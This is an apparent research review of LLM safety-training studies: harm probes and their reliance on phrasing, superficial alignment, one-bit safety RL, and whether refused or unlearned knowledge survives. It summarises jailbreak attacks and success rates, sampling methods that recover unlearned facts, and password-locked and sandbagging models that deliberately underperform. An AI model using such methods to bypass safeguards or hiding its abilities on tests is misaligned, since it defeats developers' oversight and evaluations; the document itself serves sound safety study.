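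That matches the prediction, but ordinary refusal training on the same data gave a similar pattern. It cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 4.7%, while the code attack's rose to 45.5%. Linking the signals had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts. In one test, the model refused 3.5% of them after HARC, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training and 10.9% before any extra training. HARC did reduce the code attack's success rate on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

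### What else might a probe be reading?

With 4,096 numbers per token and only a few hundred prompts, a linear probe can usually separate its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Linear probes tend to do well on the real task and badly on the control, while more complex probes often do well on both. The studies of harm mostly use linear probes or differences of means and test them on new prompts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their results.

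A more serious worry is that harmful and harmless prompts in test sets differ in style as well as harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training. On harmful prompts from two other datasets, the same kind of probe detected between 0% and 43%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require understanding of harm.

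Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how harmful prompts in these datasets are phrased.

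This shows that a probe can rely on style instead of harm when style is easier to use. The activations may still contain information about harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of another language model, similarly warns about testing probes on familiar data. It also finds that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, so a probe trained on one kind may miss another.

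The other studies only partly answer this objection. Aziz and colleagues' direction worked across languages, so it can't depend on particular English words, though translation keeps the topic and often the phrasing. Zhao and colleagues compared requests the model had handled wrongly, which helps separate harm from refusal but not from style. Their "Certainly" test is better evidence because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's statements about harm.

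*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested a probe on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probe wrongly flagged 12% of them, far fewer than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on prompts from the same collection. But its average score for the unsafe prompts in that collection was only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for harmful prompts phrased like its training data. Training the probe on a wider range of harmful prompts helped it catch more of them but raised its false alarm rate from 12% to 64%. The probe detected something about harm, but its scores still depended heavily on phrasing.

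A probe may correctly detect harm from information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a linguistic property from models that could not use it for their task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

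Steering experiments with good controls are the best reply to this objection. Kwon used a jailbreak that interferes with the start of the answer, which cut refusals in a small Qwen model from 100% to 3%. Adding the harm direction while the model answered brought refusals back to 48%, while random directions of the same size averaged 14%. Individual random directions gave refusal rates from 0% to 60%, so a comparison with only one of them could have been misleading.

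Kwon restored refusal completely by replacing the activations at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts. Another control, which used the average for harmless prompts, also restored it completely, so the replacement had worked by disrupting the jailbreak. Under a weaker version of the jailbreak, the model still refused 41 of 70 prompts. The harm score predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, which is modest evidence that the model was using the signal.

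The jailbreak wording could also raise the harm score, whatever the request, because a prompt that asks a model to play a rule-breaking persona contains a lot of suspicious text. Chua and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared their jailbreak prompts only with ordinary harmful and harmless ones, and not with harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. If those requests scored just as high, the surviving signal would show that the model had recognised a jailbreak, but not that it had recognised a harmful request.

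## Does safety training draw out what the model had, or teach it something new?

If a model's activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training may only have to connect that distinction to refusal. Otherwise, training also has to teach the model to tell the requests apart, which should take more information. Researchers have recently developed ways to measure how much information training adds.

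### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples was enough to make a pre-trained model follow instructions well. Other researchers got similar results by training less than 1% of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or by writing a good prompt with no training at all.

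Applied to safety, the hypothesis implies that a base model can already refuse harmful requests, and that safety training selects this behaviour from among many others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that making refusal phrases more probable in the first few tokens of a base model's answers made it about as safe as a model with safety training. This seems to fit the hypothesis, but it only shows that the base model could complete a refusal. A model that predicts text will usually do so once the answer begins with "I cannot", even if the request was harmless, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell when to refuse.

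Critics also complained that the hypothesis lacked definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Some took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, but they found that performance on many tasks kept improving with much more training. Without definitions, no experiment could settle the matter, because a defender could answer that the extra training only improved access to knowledge the model already had.

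### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, offered a definition. They count knowledge as superficial if a model can gain it through a change to its output layer, the last step, which turns activations into token scores:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Here h is the last layer's list of activations, W is the original table of weights and ΔW is the change. Everything before this step stays fixed, so the model processes the request as it did originally. Chen and colleagues trained ΔW to make a Llama 2 base model's token probabilities match those of the chat version, which Meta had trained for safety. They compared the result with two methods that need fewer resources: a prompt containing a few examples, and training on Zhou's 1,000 examples.

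| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers on AdvBench | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% |
| Base model with the example prompt | 7% | 4.9% |
| Base model trained on the 1,000 examples | 84% | 5.8% |
| Base model with a new output layer | 0% | 14.0% |
| Chat version | 0% | 23.0% |

The new output layer removed every harmful answer but recovered only about half of the improvement in mathematics. The model can't have been refusing everything, because its mathematics score would then have dropped to zero. So the base model's activations already held enough information to determine when to refuse using a single linear step. The new layer is in effect a probe whose output directly shapes the answer, and like other probes it may have learned how the harmful requests are phrased.

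The example prompt made the base model much safer, while training the same model on the 1,000 examples made it more harmful, probably because they taught it to be helpful to everyone. Both behaviours were easy to elicit, and the choice of examples determined which one the model showed.

A change to the output layer can still be large, though. In this model, a full ΔW would contain about 131 million numbers, enough to hold a lot of new information. Chen and colleagues copied the chat version's behaviour to avoid adding anything that safety training hadn't, but some of what they copied may have been new to the base model.

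### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to tie superficiality to one layer. They measure it by length instead. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity, for a target score δ and a model with weights θ, is:

C(T at δ, given θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

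A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to contain a great deal about language and arithmetic, but if it could use a good enough model, it might contain only a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pre-trained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "short" and report how the score changes with program length.

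Nobody can compute the shortest program that reaches the target, but the length of any program that does so is an upper limit. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a set of extra weights to add to the model. They did not count standard software libraries towards a program's length, or the work of finding the program.

The three pre-trained models began with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that.

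They then compared models before and after post-training. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on a test of instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score, so the necessary program was roughly 500 times shorter for GSM8K and 2,500 times shorter for instruction following.

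Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training brings out abilities the models gained in pre-training. A less favourable interpretation is that post-training copied the contents of the program into the weights. These models' post-training included the training data for both tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the effect. On either interpretation, the amount of information was small compared with the terabytes of text used in pre-training.

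The program needed isn't always small. The pre-trained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, about as large as the model itself. A shorter program may exist, but the result suggests that a model can have an ability at one level of performance and lack it at a higher one. The same could be true of safety. A short instruction might be enough to make a model refuse most plain harmful requests, while making it refuse nearly all jailbreaks might take far more. In the *R1-ACT* experiment, DeepSeek-8B still complied with 51% of harmful requests when it was simply told to check each request for harm.

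### Excess description length

Task complexity measures what someone has to add to a model to reach a score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model absorbs during a particular course of training. They start from the loss on each example, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A coin-flip guess has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a 95% probability has a loss of 0.05. Excess description length (EDL) is then:

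EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on test examples)

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so answers to which the model gives a higher probability take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. EDL is the total length of Alice's messages minus the length needed to send the same number of new answers with the finished model. The difference is the part of the messages that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

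Suppose two models learn to label requests as harmful or harmless, and the loss of each starts at 0.69 nats per example and ends at 0.05. The first model's loss stays at 0.69 for five examples and then drops to 0.05, so it absorbs 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 nats. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples and averages 0.32 above its final value, so it absorbs about 320 nats. Tests before and after training would give both models the same scores. The first model could probably already tell the requests apart and only needed to learn what the labels meant, while the second had to learn most of the distinction.

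The comparison also depends on how long training lasts. The table shows what would happen if training stopped after 10, 100 or 1,000 examples.

| Examples | Quick model: final loss | Quick model: EDL | Quick model: EDL per example | Slow model: final loss | Slow model: EDL | Slow model: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.032 |
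| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 320 | 0.32 |

After 100 examples the two models have the same total EDL, although the slow one has hardly improved. A low total is therefore a sign of elicitation only if performance has also risen a lot. The trend in EDL per example is more informative. It falls as the quick model gets more data, which Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation, and rises for the slow model, which they expect from teaching.

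Their companion paper, *Bits That Count*, tests this on real models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of its best performance, while teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information. In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure reflects what a model has already learned, because the researchers had taught it the related skill themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used a similar idea in reverse. It trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then studied when further training could bring those abilities back.

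*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

### What a measurement of refusal would need

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of description length for refusal. The experiments in *Bits That Count* cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Claims that safety training draws out a latent ability therefore rest on less direct evidence, such as how few examples or labels the training used.

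Measuring the loss over the whole text of each refusal could easily give a misleading result. Refusals use stock phrases, which a model can learn from a handful of examples, so the loss will drop quickly at first whether or not the model can recognise harm. Donoway and colleagues warn about this effect of format and recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. For refusal, that could be a single token that stands for "refuse" or "answer".

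The examples also need to include harmless requests, preferably some that resemble the harmful ones. If every correct response is a refusal, the model can reach a low loss by learning to refuse everything, which takes very little information and would look like elicitation.

Jailbreaks are rare, and Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which applies to only a small share of inputs adds proportionally little to the average. If jailbreaks make up 2% of the test prompts and learning to spot them saves one bit on each, the average gain is only 0.02 bits per prompt. A model could learn almost nothing about jailbreaks and still have nearly the same EDL as one that learned to handle them, so jailbreaks need to be measured separately.

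Even a careful measurement would show only how much a model's predictions improved, not what it understands. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models need to use the same one. The theory so far covers only supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers. Much recent safety training instead uses reinforcement learning, which has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones.

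### Safety training with one-bit labels

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on prompts labelled only as harmful or harmless, with no examples of good safety reasoning. The model reasoned about safety and then answered, and a simple program checked whether the answer contained a refusal phrase. Refusing earned a reward on harmful prompts and a penalty on harmless ones. A separate reward model scored the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts, to keep the model useful.

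Fewer than 200 training steps produced large improvements. Each step used a batch of 16, so this training used at most 3,200 labels, which would fit in 400 bytes at one bit each. The table shows three models before and after training. PAIR is an automated attacker that keeps revising its prompt.

| Model | Attack success: WildGuardTest | Attack success: PAIR | Harmless CoCoNot prompts answered | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
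|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

The gains are large for so few labels, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues report that usefulness held steady or improved, but the Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics.

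All three models had already been through their developers' safety training, so their improvement shows that a few labels can strengthen an existing tendency. The *Safety Instincts* experiments produced a similar effect without labels. Zhang and colleagues' AlphaAlign-Zero run is a more relevant test of what pre-training supplies. It started from the Qwen2.5-3B base model and used only the safety reward. The trained model resisted attacks better than Qwen's own instruction-trained version. It recognised harmful content from early in training and refused harmless prompts less often as training went on.

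Zhang and colleagues describe this run as using no supervised safety data, but it still used the harmful and harmless labels. Much of the safe behaviour also came from the prompt template, which instructed the model to assess the safety of each question before answering and supplied the sentence to use for a refusal. The model therefore had to learn only when to use that sentence. Zhang and colleagues chose the template partly because it made correct responses more likely at the start of training, so that reinforcement learning had some to reward. Testing the base model with the template but no training would take little compute and would show how much of the behaviour the prompt produces by itself.

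The refusals may not come from an understanding of harm learned from ordinary text, either. Zhang and colleagues compiled their list of refusal phrases from the models' outputs before training, and it includes "As an AI" and "As a language model". A base model would be unlikely to use such phrases unless its pre-training data contained the output of earlier chatbots. If its refusals came from that output, they were latent in the base model because the earlier chatbots had been trained to refuse.

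### Teaching a model to judge its answers

AlphaAlign rewards a model for refusing at the right time. SInternal, a method from several of the same researchers, trains only the model's ability to judge whether answers are safe. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models that had learned to answer safely could also tell which answers were safe. They gave three DeepSeek reasoning models a set of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. The F1 score below combines the share of unsafe answers a model caught with the share of the answers it flagged that were unsafe. STAR-1 trains a model to imitate safe reasoning and answers.

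| Model | Random guessing | No safety training | After STAR-1 | After reinforcement learning | After SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| Llama 8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

Before safety training, the smallest model did worse than guessing and the other two did only somewhat better. The Llama model is the DeepSeek-8B that missed the risk in more than half of its own WildJailbreak failures, so the two results are consistent. Learning to imitate safe answers made every model a worse judge. These results are a problem for the idea that safety training simply connects sound judgement to behaviour, because these models had little sound judgement to connect.

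Zhang and colleagues had each model write eight answers to every training prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet then checked each answer against the safety rules and wrote a critique and a verdict. For each harmful prompt, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer, and they dropped the prompt if the eight answers were all safe or all unsafe. They trained the models to produce the critiques and verdicts, but never to write safe answers.

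Their answers became much safer anyway. The 14-billion-parameter model's attack success rate fell from 44.4% to 6.8% on WildJailbreak, which also supplied some of the training prompts, and from 52.6% to 19.2% on Fortress, a jailbreak benchmark that supplied none. The model also answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest prompts (98.0%, up from 95.6%). STAR-1, which did train on safe answers, left attack success at 18.4% on WildJailbreak and 28.2% on Fortress.

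The models could already write safe answers, so the most natural explanation is that training drew out the refusals and taught the models to judge when to refuse. Keeping all the prompts would have given 5,915 training examples, and Zhang and colleagues report about 6,000, which implies that almost every harmful prompt had at least one safe and one unsafe answer among its eight. If so, these models could already answer nearly every harmful prompt safely but could not reliably tell when they should. Safe Trigger, which trained models on safety analyses they had written themselves, had suggested that models already possessed more of that judgement.

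Two questions about this explanation remain open. Claude wrote the training critiques and supplied the correct verdicts for the table, so part of the rise in F1 may reflect agreement with Claude. Visible self-checking also doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety. On jailbreak prompts, SInternal raised the share of reasoning traces with a self-check from 16.0% to 50.4%, and nearly all of those traces ended safely. But the published rates imply that safe answers also rose from about 17% to 58% among traces without a self-check. Either the models had begun to judge their answers without writing it down, or the training had made them more cautious in some other way.

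Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the verdicts without the critiques. Attack success on Fortress was then 46.8%, hardly better than with no training. Reinforcement learning on the same starting model also gave only a yes-or-no signal, but it brought the rate down to 12.2%. Taken alone, the verdict-only result would suggest that the model didn't already understand why the answers were unsafe, since the verdicts should have been enough to draw that understanding out. But a yes-or-no signal can evidently reduce attack success a lot when it rewards the behaviour itself, so the explanations may matter mainly when the model is trained to judge answers.

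### Can reinforcement learning produce an answer the model never gave?

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If all the answers are unsafe, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers, a prompt that gets a safe answer 30% of the time will produce a mix of safe and unsafe answers 94% of the time. If the chance of a safe answer is one in a thousand, a mix appears less than 1% of the time. Training on other prompts can still change how the model answers this one, so an answer that never appeared before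 training may appear afterwards.

Researchers have argued about the same question in mathematics since 2025. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is the best-of-N formula with correct answers in place of safe ones. Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempt, but that the base model solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more probable and lost some rarer ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied that much longer training produced solutions to problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure itself, because with enough attempts a base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. This objection is even stronger for safety, because a model that refuses at random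 would eventually decline every harmful request.

The most direct safety evidence comes from the SInternal experiments. One of the benchmarks, HCoT, contains attacks that hijack a model's reasoning, and the training data included none of the benchmark's prompts. Before any safety training, the attacks succeeded every time.

| Attack success on HCoT | No safety training | Reinforcement learning only | SInternal only | SInternal, then reinforcement learning |
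|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 96% | 92% | 64% |
| Llama 8B | 100% | 94% | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen 14B | 100% | 96% | 90% | 62% |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing on HCoT. On WildJailbreak, where the starting models already gave safe answers about half the time, the same training cut attack success to between 4.4% and 12.4%, as we'd expect if reinforcement learning mainly strengthens behaviour that is already fairly common. SInternal alone didn't help much on HCoT either, but it made the reinforcement learning that followed far more effective. The critiques may have given the models a judgement that they rarely acted on until the rewards encouraged them to.

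Zhang and colleagues write that only this combination showed any defence against HCoT. That is slightly too strong, because starting the Llama model with STAR-1 and then applying reinforcement learning also reduced attack success, to 78%.

The starting rate of 100% also doesn't prove that safe answers were absent. Every rate on this benchmark is an even number, so the benchmark probably has only 50 prompts. Finding no safe answers in 50 attempts is consistent with an average safe-answer rate as high as 6%. After reinforcement learning alone, the models gave safe answers to only two or three prompts.

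For a proper test, researchers would sample thousands of answers to each prompt from the starting model and set aside the prompts that never got a safe answer. They would then train the model on the remaining prompts and check whether it gave safe answers to the ones they had set aside. They would also need to test harmless versions of the set-aside prompts.

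## When a model resists jailbreaks, is the dangerous knowledge gone or withheld?

A model that withstands every jailbreak a tester tries may still contain hazardous knowledge. AlphaAlign and SInternal made models much harder to jailbreak, but neither method was designed to remove the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects. Whether that knowledge survives matters most for open models, because anyone with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing.

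### Three explanations for a refusal

When a model refuses a dangerous question or answers it badly, it may never have learned the answer. It may have learned the answer and lost it, by accident in later training or through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Or it may still have the answer and withhold it.

A refusal is consistent with all three, because a model can learn to refuse questions on subjects it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, showed this with medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with medical content removed, then taught the largest ones to refuse medical questions and answer others. One of these, trained on text with individual medical words and phrases removed, refused medical questions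 twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease.

A wrong answer is no better evidence than a refusal that the knowledge is gone. Some filtered models wrote fluent, false medical advice, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease, but a model that was withholding its knowledge could write the same thing.

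In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) created a clear case of withholding. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" when the prompt named the answer as something to forget, and to answer normally otherwise. In a small test, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model replied "forgot" every time it should have and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. The correct answer appeared in the models' middle layers and persisted until the last layer, where "forgot" replaced it.

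Losing knowledge is harder to define. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a toy model with a single weight, which is also its output. The model trains once on a secret label, either +1 or −1, and then on many examples labelled 0. Each later example shrinks the weight towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty such examples leave it at about 0.0005 or −0.0005, depending on the label. The output looks like zero in both cases, but the label can still be read from the sign of the weight.

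The table is a rough guide to what different tests should find.

| Test | Never learned | Lost | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks or many samples | Correct only by luck | Correct only by luck | Correct more often than luck allows |
| Probe on the activations | No specific answer | Little or nothing | May find the answer |
| Training on unrelated text | No recovery | No recovery | Ability may return |
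| Training on the material itself | Slow | Slow, or faster if traces remain | Fast |

### Reading refused answers from activations

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for refused answers in a model's activations on prompts that didn't ask for them. They asked three open models for figures about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 fictional people. Typical questions were about the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share who regularly lie at work. The models refused 63% of these requests on average, but gave numbers when jailbroken.

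Next, the researchers gave each model a harmless sentence stating only that a document described a certain occupation, country or person. They recorded the activations at the last token and trained a linear regression on them to predict the number the model had given under the jailbreak. They then tested the regression on entities left out of its training data. For occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most attributes in Gemma 2 9B, and above 0.9 for some. The correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6.

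They also trained probes on the models' base versions, which answer such questions without a jailbreak, and applied these probes without retraining to the safety-trained versions. For many attributes of countries and occupations, the probes predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the safety-trained model. Transfer was much weaker for leaders and fictional people. Where transfer worked, safety training must have left the relevant parts of the activations largely unchanged.

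A last experiment asked which of two entities had more of some attribute, for 15,000 random pairs. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a score s for each entity, using the formula:

P(i chosen over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

For Gemma 2 9B, these scores and the probes ranked occupations by IQ and by share of women in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.7. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the model actively uses the refused information. That goes further than the evidence, because they also had to jailbreak the models to get the comparisons, which might be why the two sets of answers agree. A better test would be to alter the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the choices change.

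It is also unclear how much of this was knowledge. The topics were contested social statistics, many of which nobody can measure reliably, and the probes predicted a model's answers rather than the true figures. A jailbroken model may make up a figure. Probes trained on activations from the jailbreak prompts usually predicted the answers better, by more than 0.1 in nearly every case for one of the two jailbreaks. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that this may be a sign that the models were inventing answers.

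A probe could predict well from the harmless sentence even if the model had no stored answer. The activations for "surgeon" probably carry information about income and education. A regression could combine these into an estimate of IQ, and so could the model when a jailbreak makes it give a number. The probes did much worse on fictional people, who are a useful check because no facts about them exist. But the probes also did much worse on political leaders, whose heights and numbers of children are on record.

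The study is good evidence that safety training can leave a model's associations intact while keeping them out of its answers. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge of how to make weapons, because weapon-making instructions consist of many precise steps, and a probe that predicts a single number can't show whether the model contains those steps.

### Answers that return with more samples

Repeated sampling can test for withheld knowledge without access to the activations. Researchers usually check an unlearned model by greedy decoding, which shows only one answer to each question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, argue that this makes unlearning look far more successful than it is. They draw k answers to a question, give each a score S from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten material it reveals, and define:

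leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

This is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If every score is 0 or 1, it is the chance that at least one answer leaks. The estimate uses 200 answers per question and extends the method that Chen and colleagues used for code.

To describe how leakage grows, they fit a curve:

leak@k ≈ 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

The larger γ is, the faster leakage rises with the number of samples. The part that has not leaked shrinks as a power law, like the average failure rates that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

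Their main test used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, so a model can learn facts about them only from the benchmark's training data. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on all 200, then tried to remove what it had learned about 20 of them using different unlearning methods. The table shows leakage at temperature 1, judged by a model that checks whether an answer implies the correct one.

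| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 can't all be attributed to withheld knowledge, because the model that never trained on the 20 authors also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622. With 128 attempts, that model can guess many of the answers, and the judge may also accept some wrong ones. The evidence of retention is therefore the gap between an unlearned model and the never-trained model. At 128 samples, this gap is 0.21 for GradDiff and 0.12 for NPO, while BLUR-NPO leaks less than the never-trained model.

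When a model is sampled many times, a lucky guess can look like remembered knowledge. One question in a second benchmark, MUSE-News, is about which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never trained on the news article gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of its 64 answers. MUSE-News scores answers by their word overlap with the correct one. On that measure, leakage after unlearning with NPO rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, close to the 0.97 before unlearning.

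Leakage depended heavily on the decoding settings, most of all on top-p, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. When p was 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k, even at temperature 1. At p = 1, the model could occasionally draw an improbable first token of the forgotten answer and then produce the rest with high probability.

The third benchmark, WMDP, uses questions related to dangerous biology. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model after RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a random vector. When they sampled with high randomness, the model's leakage also rose as they drew more samples, both on multiple-choice questions and in free answers. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence, since random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of hitting the right one at least once in eight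 tries. After NPO, the same model's leakage stayed at 26% however many samples they drew. NPO had damaged the model so badly that it wrote gibberish in free answers, and it chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when that was an option.

Their own method, RULE, trains against the leaks. After a first round of ordinary unlearning, the model answers each forgotten question many times. The researchers add the leaked answers to the material the model must unlearn, train again and repeat. On TOFU, this cut leak@128 to 0.041, and the model did slightly better than the original on the authors it was supposed to remember. On MUSE-News, leak@128 was still 0.68, and the model's average score on the news it should have kept fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20.

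The TOFU result is a practical success, but 0.041 is far below the 0.622 of a model that never saw the data. Since a model without the knowledge sometimes guesses right, one that almost never does has either stopped giving real answers to those questions or learned which answers to avoid, which requires some information about the right ones. RULE may have made the model withhold the knowledge unusually thoroughly.

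### Abilities hidden on purpose

Failing to elicit an ability from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless the same method works on models known to have a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested elicitation methods on models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and training on one locked task could unlock others. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations also worked in many cases.

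A lock that researchers install with a short course of training may be unusually easy to remove with more training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) qualifies its own successes by cautioning that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged in training or because of their reasoning about the situation. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. The paper's evidence is also limited to ten models and one team of investigators, who tried several promising detection techniques only after they had learned which models were sandbagging.

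If an elicitation method fails on a locked model, its failure on other models shouldn't count as evidence that the knowledge is absent. A method that succeeds on a locked model has passed only an easy test.

### Models that never saw the material

Researchers can also make a model that lacks the knowledge from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

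Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard WMDP biology questions right, whereas random guessing among the four options would get 25%. To measure the missing knowledge, the researchers therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

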